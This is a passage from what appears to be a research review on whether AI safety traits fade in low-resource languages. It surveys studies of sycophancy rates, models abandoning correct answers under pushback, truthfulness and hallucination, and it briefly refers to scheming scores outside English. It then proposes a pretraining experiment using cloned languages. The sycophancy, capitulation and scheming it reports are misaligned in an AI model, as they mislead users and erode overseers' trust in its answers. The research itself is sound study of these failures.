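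score of a reply = sum of the log probabilities of its tokens / number of tokens

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. The model doesn't write any text, so nobody can mistake poor grammar for misbehavior. The table gives the rates in percent. The tier with the least data is Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 scarcest languages |
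|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

All six models were most sycophantic in the lowest-resource languages. The sycophancy study covers a much wider range of languages than the scheming study and classifies Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese as high-resource.

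But a forced choice doesn't rule out incomprehension. A model that cannot read a prompt might choose between the replies more or less at random, which would give a rate of 50%. Suppose that a model understands a share u of the prompts, and that its rate on those is r, the same as in high-resource languages. Then

sycophancy rate = u × r + (1 − u) × 50%

Qwen's rate would rise from 26.3% to 45.2%, with no change in its willingness to agree, if it understood only a fifth of the prompts in the scarcest languages and chose at random on the rest. Random choice doesn't explain rates above 50%, and on dangerous topics several models passed 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Those rates could come from real sycophancy or from the wording of the replies. In the published examples, the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's phrases, and a model can predict repeated words without understanding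 them.

Shah and colleagues found that the gap was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points in Qwen), and concluded that safety training gives no extra protection where it is most needed. But a model that couldn't understand the prompts would show the same pattern, because it couldn't distinguish dangerous topics from neutral ones.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had practically no gap in sycophancy between high- and low-resource languages. Most of the low-resource languages in the study are Indian, and both models have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently. The researchers take this as causal evidence that poor tokenizers make models sycophantic, but Sarvam's developers also trained it on more data in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data. Adding script and language family to a regression on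 resource tier improved the fit for every model, but with 18 scripts and 10 families among 38 languages, so many added variables would almost certainly improve the fit even if neither script nor family affected sycophancy.

Translation could also matter. The researchers used NLLB, an older translation model, for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and for none of the high-resource ones. Two people checked the translations in each language and gave the same rating 90% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how good the translations were.

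#### Giving up a correct answer

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, accounted for ignorance more directly. They asked multiple-choice questions, then pushed back without suggesting another answer, for example by saying that most people disagree. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer. The table shows, in percent, their English and Japanese results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

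| Model | Correct at first, English | Correct at first, Japanese | Correct answers abandoned, English | Correct answers abandoned, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 37 | 51 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70 | 60 | 64 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79 | 76 | 26 | 23 |

In Japanese, Qwen knew less but held on to what it knew far more often. The researchers also tested Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, and Qwen gave way most often in English on both of their sets of questions. This is the reverse of what the first view predicts. (Qwen may also have been less responsive to anything the user said in Japanese, which would look like steadiness.)

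Shah and colleagues place all six languages in their top tier. In their study, the same model's rates differed by 19 points between the top and bottom tiers, while here they differ by 54 points within the top tier alone. The two studies measure different things, but the comparison suggests that sycophancy depends on much more than the amount of text.

The most effective remedy was to have the models reason in English before answering in the original language, which reduced abandoned answers by 16 to 34 percentage points. Just asking them to reason step by step worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit probably came from the reasoning, not the switch to English.

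An experiment with older commercial models found no consistent order among the languages either. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, presented models with 353 opinions in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of them in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most often in French, at 43%, and with just 2% in Portuguese. The prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, so some of the agreement may not have been sycophantic.

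### Truthfulness and admitting ignorance

Tests of truthfulness mix honesty with knowledge, and the scoring method can create or remove a gradient. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA from English into four languages. They scored six instruction-trained models both by how much probability each model gave to the true answers in a fixed list and by having a judge model evaluate the answers each model wrote.

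| Average score (%) | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Written answers | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |

When models write their own answers, truthfulness falls steadily as data in the language becomes scarcer, but when they choose from fixed answers, only Basque stands out. People who read a sample of the written answers agreed more with the judge's ratings than with the fixed-answer scores, and they also found a large drop in Basque. They rated 67% of Llama 3 8B's answers truthful in English and 34% in Basque.

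The same readers rated Llama 3 70B, before instruction training, as truthful 36% of the time in English and 58% in Spanish. The Spanish score was higher mostly because the model gave informative answers only 67% of the time in Spanish, compared with 98% in English, and the test counts answers like "I have no comment" as truthful.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no gradient at all. They estimated how often 11 small open models hallucinated, meaning that they made unfounded or false statements, when answering questions based on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. A detector flagged suspect tokens, and the researchers corrected for its errors:

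hallucination rate = (flagged tokens × precision) / (all tokens × recall)

Across the 30 languages, the average hallucination rate was unrelated to a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although Sindhi has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%. For 25 of the languages, though, the researchers estimated the detector's precision (the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags) from errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. They also did not check how fully the models answered, so a vague answer could have scored well.

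*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports the opposite, with models hallucinating less in English and German than in Danish and especially Icelandic. According to the paper, its classifier may raise more false alarms in languages with less text, and splitting words into more tokens may inflate the rates.

Admitting ignorance is closer to honesty itself. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models medical questions in 15 languages and told them to say so if they were unsure. All 13 did this least reliably in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the four languages with the least text. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 91% in languages with a moderate amount of text to 84% in these four, and the much smaller Phi-4-mini's fell from 91% to 25%. A model should admit ignorance more often where it knows less, so this is some of the better evidence that honesty weakens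 as text becomes scarce. It doesn't show that honesty weakens faster than ability, and some models may have failed to understand the instruction.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. They trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem could be solved, then checked how often the probe's prediction matched the verdict in the model's written answer.

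| Model | Problems solved, English → Greek (%) | Probe and answer agree, English → Greek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3 → 56.5 | 61.2 → 62.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.3 → 49.8 | 71.2 → 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 → 14.4 | 54.4 → 49.8 |

Gemma and Qwen solved fewer problems in Greek, but their answers matched their internal activity slightly better than in English. Llama, the weakest of the three, did worse on both measures. The Qwen model is a version of the one that Truong and colleagues audited, so its higher scheming scores outside English do not seem to reflect a general tendency to write one thing while representing another. But the differences are small, and the researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so it may not capture what a model "believes".

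*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), an older study of moral judgment, also found no gradient between high-resource and low-resource languages. It compared 19 models with human preferences about whom to save in an unavoidable accident, in more than 100 languages. The models matched those preferences about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but most did not match them closely in any language. If a model has hardly learned a trait even in English, it has little of that trait to lose in languages with less training text.

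## What happens when researchers set the amount of text themselves?

Researchers who train their own models can decide how much text in each language to include, while those who study finished models can only adjust for confounders such as script and grammar. If researchers randomly choose whether Hindi or Korean gets more text, script and grammar can correlate with the amount only by chance, and repeating the random choice makes such a correlation less likely. Longpre and colleagues set the amounts in their 774 training runs, but measured only how well the models predicted text.

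### Cloned languages

Even in a controlled experiment, natural languages differ in grammar and in the subjects their texts cover. Researchers can avoid this by cloning a language. A model receives text as a list of token numbers. If the vocabulary has 30,000 entries, adding 30,000 to every number turns an English document into one in a new "language". The new document has the same grammar, content and style but shares no tokens with English, and the model isn't given the mapping between the two sets of tokens.

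Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, split 1.2 billion tokens of English books between English and its clones in different proportions. They trained small models (85 million parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary) on these mixtures and calculated how much text a single-language model would need to reach the same perplexity. The table shows results for one clone, in millions of tokens.

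| Text in the clone | Text in other versions of English | Perplexity | Equivalent single-language text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | none | 48.4 | 120 |
| 120 | 1,080 in one | 32.8 | 250 |
| 120 | 120 in each of nine | 35.7 | 200 |
| 67 | 600 in one, 67 in each of eight | 33.4 | 237 |
| 600 | none | 25.3 | 600 |
| 600 | 600 in one | 26.1 | 534 |

Adding a dominant language made the clone's 120 million tokens more than twice as valuable, while adding a second language of equal size made the model slightly worse on the clone. The model did better on the clone with 67 million tokens of it and a dominant language than with 120 million tokens and no dominant language.

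The order of training also mattered. In one run, the clone supplied 10% of the text in the first half and 90% in the second, so its total was the same as in an even split. Both languages had a perplexity of 26.1 with the even split. In this run, the clone's perplexity was lower, at 24.4, while the other language's was only slightly higher, at 26.5.

Schäfer and colleagues examined the models' internals to find the reason. With an even split, the model's representations of matching tokens were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the similarity was 0.28, and training on matching sentences also changed the model's weights in more similar ways. A dominant language apparently leads the model to reuse what it has already learned.

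The benefit was much smaller between natural languages. Adding 1,080 million tokens of English to 120 million of French had the same effect as adding 5% more French text, or 27% more if tokens found in both languages were treated as the same token. This benefit disappeared with longer training but grew in a larger model.

These results add to the problems with token counts, because the value of a Khmer token may depend on how much of the training text is in English. Comparing languages within one model partly avoids this problem, since the share of English is the same for all of them. The problem remains when comparing models, because two models trained on equal amounts of Khmer could have learned quite different amounts from it.

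### What crosses from one language to another

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, set doses for individual facts. They invented 2,048 facts about things that don't exist, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and divided them into 16 groups. Each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages during pretraining. They then estimated how much each appearance improved the model's answers in language A:

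accuracy in A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

transfer from B to A = 100% × β_B / β_A

A transfer of 100% would mean that training on a fact in language B helps as much as training on it in A. Transfer averaged 0.9% over the two directions in a model with 360 million parameters trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Between English and its clone, transfer was about zero at both sizes, so facts can fail to transfer even without differences in grammar or culture. But Gaber and colleagues tested only even splits, where Schäfer and colleagues also found no benefit between clones.

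The English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only the English half or only the Arabic half of its data. Some general ability therefore transferred between the languages, though facts hardly did. Refusal may also transfer at a different rate from general ability.

Script seems to matter mainly through shared words. When Gaber and colleagues wrote Arabic in Latin letters, transfer stayed at about zero. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order, it rose to 12.6%. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), transfer of a rule about sentence structure similarly nearly vanished when the languages shared no vocabulary. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed certain facts from Persian text and then trained an English model further on that text.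 When questioned in Persian, the model could use only a small fraction of what it had learned in English.

### Mixtures of natural languages

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) trained models at a larger scale, with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and 30 languages. One series of runs fixed the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English. The other languages' average loss stayed about the same until English reached 40%, then rose. A second series held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, and the other languages' average loss hardly changed.

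English did not crowd out the other languages, but it didn't give them the large benefit seen with clones either. The average may hide gains in the scarcest languages. Training order mattered less than it did for clones. Starting with English or with a few major languages led to about the same final loss in the remaining ones.

A test with Slavic languages suggests that having a related dominant language matters more when the other languages have less text. English and Russian worked about equally well as the dominant language when either supplied up to half of the text. Russian was slightly better at 60% or more, which left less text for the other Slavic languages. If the same holds for refusal, a related language would help most where text is scarcest, and a regression that assumes kinship has the same effect at every amount of text would not capture this difference.

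### Languages no model has seen

In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) constructed unseen languages from ten natural ones, including Turkish, Hindi and French, by replacing each letter with another according to a fixed, reversible scheme. They gave GPT-5.1 a dictionary, sample translations and notes on grammar, and asked it to translate. Its scores for translating into English rose as it received more help, but its scores for translating out of English hardly improved. With all this help, 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible mark, compared with 1% of those out of English.

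A model may therefore begin to read a language before it can write it, as Qwen3's nonsensical replies in Swahili also suggested. But *Rashid* varies the amount of reference material in the prompt, not the amount of training text, and Bafna and colleagues left training at different data scales to future work.

### Safety is missing from these experiments

None of these experiments measured refusal. No one seems to have published an experiment that sets the amount of pretraining text in a language and then measures both safety and ability. Foroutan and colleagues skipped training after pretraining because of its cost, and Neuwinger and colleagues varied the number of safety examples but not the pretraining text.

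The closest experiment is an older one on stereotypes, reported in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models, each on 52 billion tokens of a single language (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish), and a sixth on an equal mixture of all five. The mixed model had only a fifth as much text in each language, but was less biased and answered more questions correctly. It was also slightly larger, because it needed a bigger vocabulary. The experiment compared only two amounts of text, and the models had no safety training, so it provides little evidence about refusal.

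### A feasible experiment

An experiment could use a Latin square, in which every language receives every budget exactly once. The next table shows one for six languages and six training runs, with budgets in millions of tokens. Each run would also include about 31 billion tokens of English, bringing its total to 40 billion.

| Run | Cloned English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
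| 1 | 10 | 600 | 40 | 6,000 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 6,000 | 150 | 2,000 | 10 | 600 |
| 3 | 150 | 2,000 | 10 | 600 | 40 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 10 | 2,000 | 150 | 6,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 150 | 6,000 | 40 | 600 | 10 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 40 | 600 | 10 | 2,000 | 150 |

Here, a language's average amount of text doesn't depend on which language it is, so the variance inflation that affects comparisons of natural languages disappears. Every run has the same amount of English and the same total in other languages, which limits the problem that Schäfer and colleagues found. Researchers would assign the languages to columns at random. They would also count tokens by content instead of raw size, as *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) does for small models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese.

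To vary script separately, researchers would repeat all six runs with the Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai text converted into Latin letters. They would leave the clone unchanged to show how much results vary between repeated runs. Where possible, they could also match the texts' topics. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) provides a trillion tokens of pretraining text translated in parallel across 36 languages, although machine translation has its own style.

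The lowest text budget has to be small because models learn some abilities from little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested, in 101 languages, whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Before later training, accuracy averaged 65% in languages with under 10 million tokens in a web crawl, 83% in those with 10 million to 1 billion, and 98% in the largest. Guessing scores 50%, so the first two groups achieved 32% and 69% of the largest languages' gain over guessing. The amount of text that gives half the full gain in grammar is therefore probably around 10 million tokens, at least for large models.

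All twelve models would get the same safety training, in English only. If the ordinary instruction examples cover every language but the refusals are all in English, a model could learn that requests in Thai always get an answer. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, found a similar problem in tiny models trained on two artificial languages. Facts transferred poorly when the language itself was a good clue to the answer. But if the instruction examples are also in English only, a model may not learn to answer in Thai at all. Later training takes little compute, so researchers could try both versions on each pretrained model, along with a third that has no safety examples, to measure how often the model refuses without them.

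The test requests that Aziz and colleagues used already exist in all five natural languages. Selectivity on these requests would measure safety, and the quality of the answers to the harmless ones would measure ability. The clone needs no translator because researchers can convert the English requests into it exactly and convert the answers back, so the judge reads only English.

Each run would train a model with 2 billion parameters and take about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. One data-center chip, at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would finish a run in about 330 hours. All twelve runs would take about 4,000 chip-hours, which a university could afford.

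### What each view predicts

The next table gives invented predictions as percentages of the way from the floor to the English level. Ability gets halfway with 150 million tokens. On the first view, ability generalizes further than safety, so refusal needs ten times as much text to get halfway. On the second, both depend on shared concepts, so refusal needs the same amount. The last column shows refusal needing a tenth as much, as Millidge's argument about judgment suggests.

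| Text in the language (millions of tokens) | Ability | Refusal, first view | Refusal, second view | Refusal, Millidge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| 40 | 21 | 3 | 21 | 73 |
| 150 | 50 | 9 | 50 | 91 |
| 600 | 80 | 29 | 80 | 98 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 57 | 93 | 99 |
| 6,000 | 98 | 80 | 98 | 100 |

At 150 million tokens the predictions differ by at least 41 points, far more than the error from about 500 requests of each kind.

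The third view, that other differences between languages produce the gradient, predicts that refusal will differ between Russian and Thai, or between scripts, at the same budget, and will depend only weakly on the budget itself. The clone is the hardest test for this view. If refusal lagged behind ability in the clone, the cause could not be grammar, subject matter or translation, because the clone shares all of them with English, but it could still be the clone's separate vocabulary.

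Refusal could also keep pace with ability in the clone but lag behind it in the five natural languages, which would suggest that scarce text harms refusal only in languages that differ from English.

### Models with known language shares

A cheaper study could use existing models, but few developers publish enough about their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two met their standard for reporting the languages in the pretraining data. Llama 2 met the standard, but Llama 3.1 did not. Chen and Jumelet note that the developers of Gemma 3 and 4, Llama 3, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and TinyAya have not released their training data.

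The most useful candidates are these:

| Model | What is public | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Code to recreate all the training data, in 1,811 languages | Developers filtered out toxic text, perhaps unevenly |
| Models from Foroutan and colleagues | Language mixtures, with up to 400 languages | No safety training |
| Models from *TokEval* | Shares of 30 languages besides English | Little training text |
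| Llama 2 | Language percentages | Outdated, and about 90% English |

*Apertus* (2025) is the best starting point, since researchers can count the tokens in each language themselves. Neuwinger and colleagues have already measured its harmful answers in 60 languages. In *TokEval* (2026), which compares tokenizers, Russian has the most text after English, 266 times as much as Tamil. Researchers could give all these models the same later training and compare their safety scores. *Multi-SFT* (2026) did this kind of training on nine models with one set of instruction examples. The confounders would remain, but the amounts of text would be known.

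### Can small models show the behavior?

The main objection to the proposed experiment is that a model with 2 billion parameters may have too little ability for any loss to be measurable. It could hardly carry out a dangerous request in English, let alone in Thai. The experiment would have to measure help with simple harmless tasks and assume that harmful tasks follow the same curve. *Who Pays More for Safety?* had to drop Korean from its own training experiment because its small models could not write the language properly, although the released 32-billion-parameter model could.

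Refusal appears in small models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) studies chat models with as few as 1.8 billion parameters, though their developers trained them on much more than 40 billion tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes pretraining a model from scratch on English, with settings designed for small models, and then giving it safety training, so doing both is practical on a modest budget.

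A more serious problem is that small models may share less of what they learn between languages. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that small models at first learned several languages almost entirely separately. One of their models needed five times as many training steps to reach the same loss on eight clones of English as on English alone. With no sharing, it would have needed eight times as many. If safety training were only in English, weak sharing would hurt refusal in Thai more than ability in Thai, so the experiment could favor the first view merely because the models were small.

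Researchers could check this by repeating a few runs at 500 million and 7 billion parameters. If the gap between the two half-maximal doses shrank as models grew, the result from small models would not apply to large ones.

Another option is to start from an existing English model with 8 billion parameters and add the six languages through further pretraining, before any safety training. Training on the 8.8 billion tokens of new text would cost about as much as one of the twelve runs. The model would already be capable in English, but it would have learned English first, and Schäfer and colleagues found that the order in which a model learns languages matters. Neither version could test honesty or scheming, because those tests need even more capable models.
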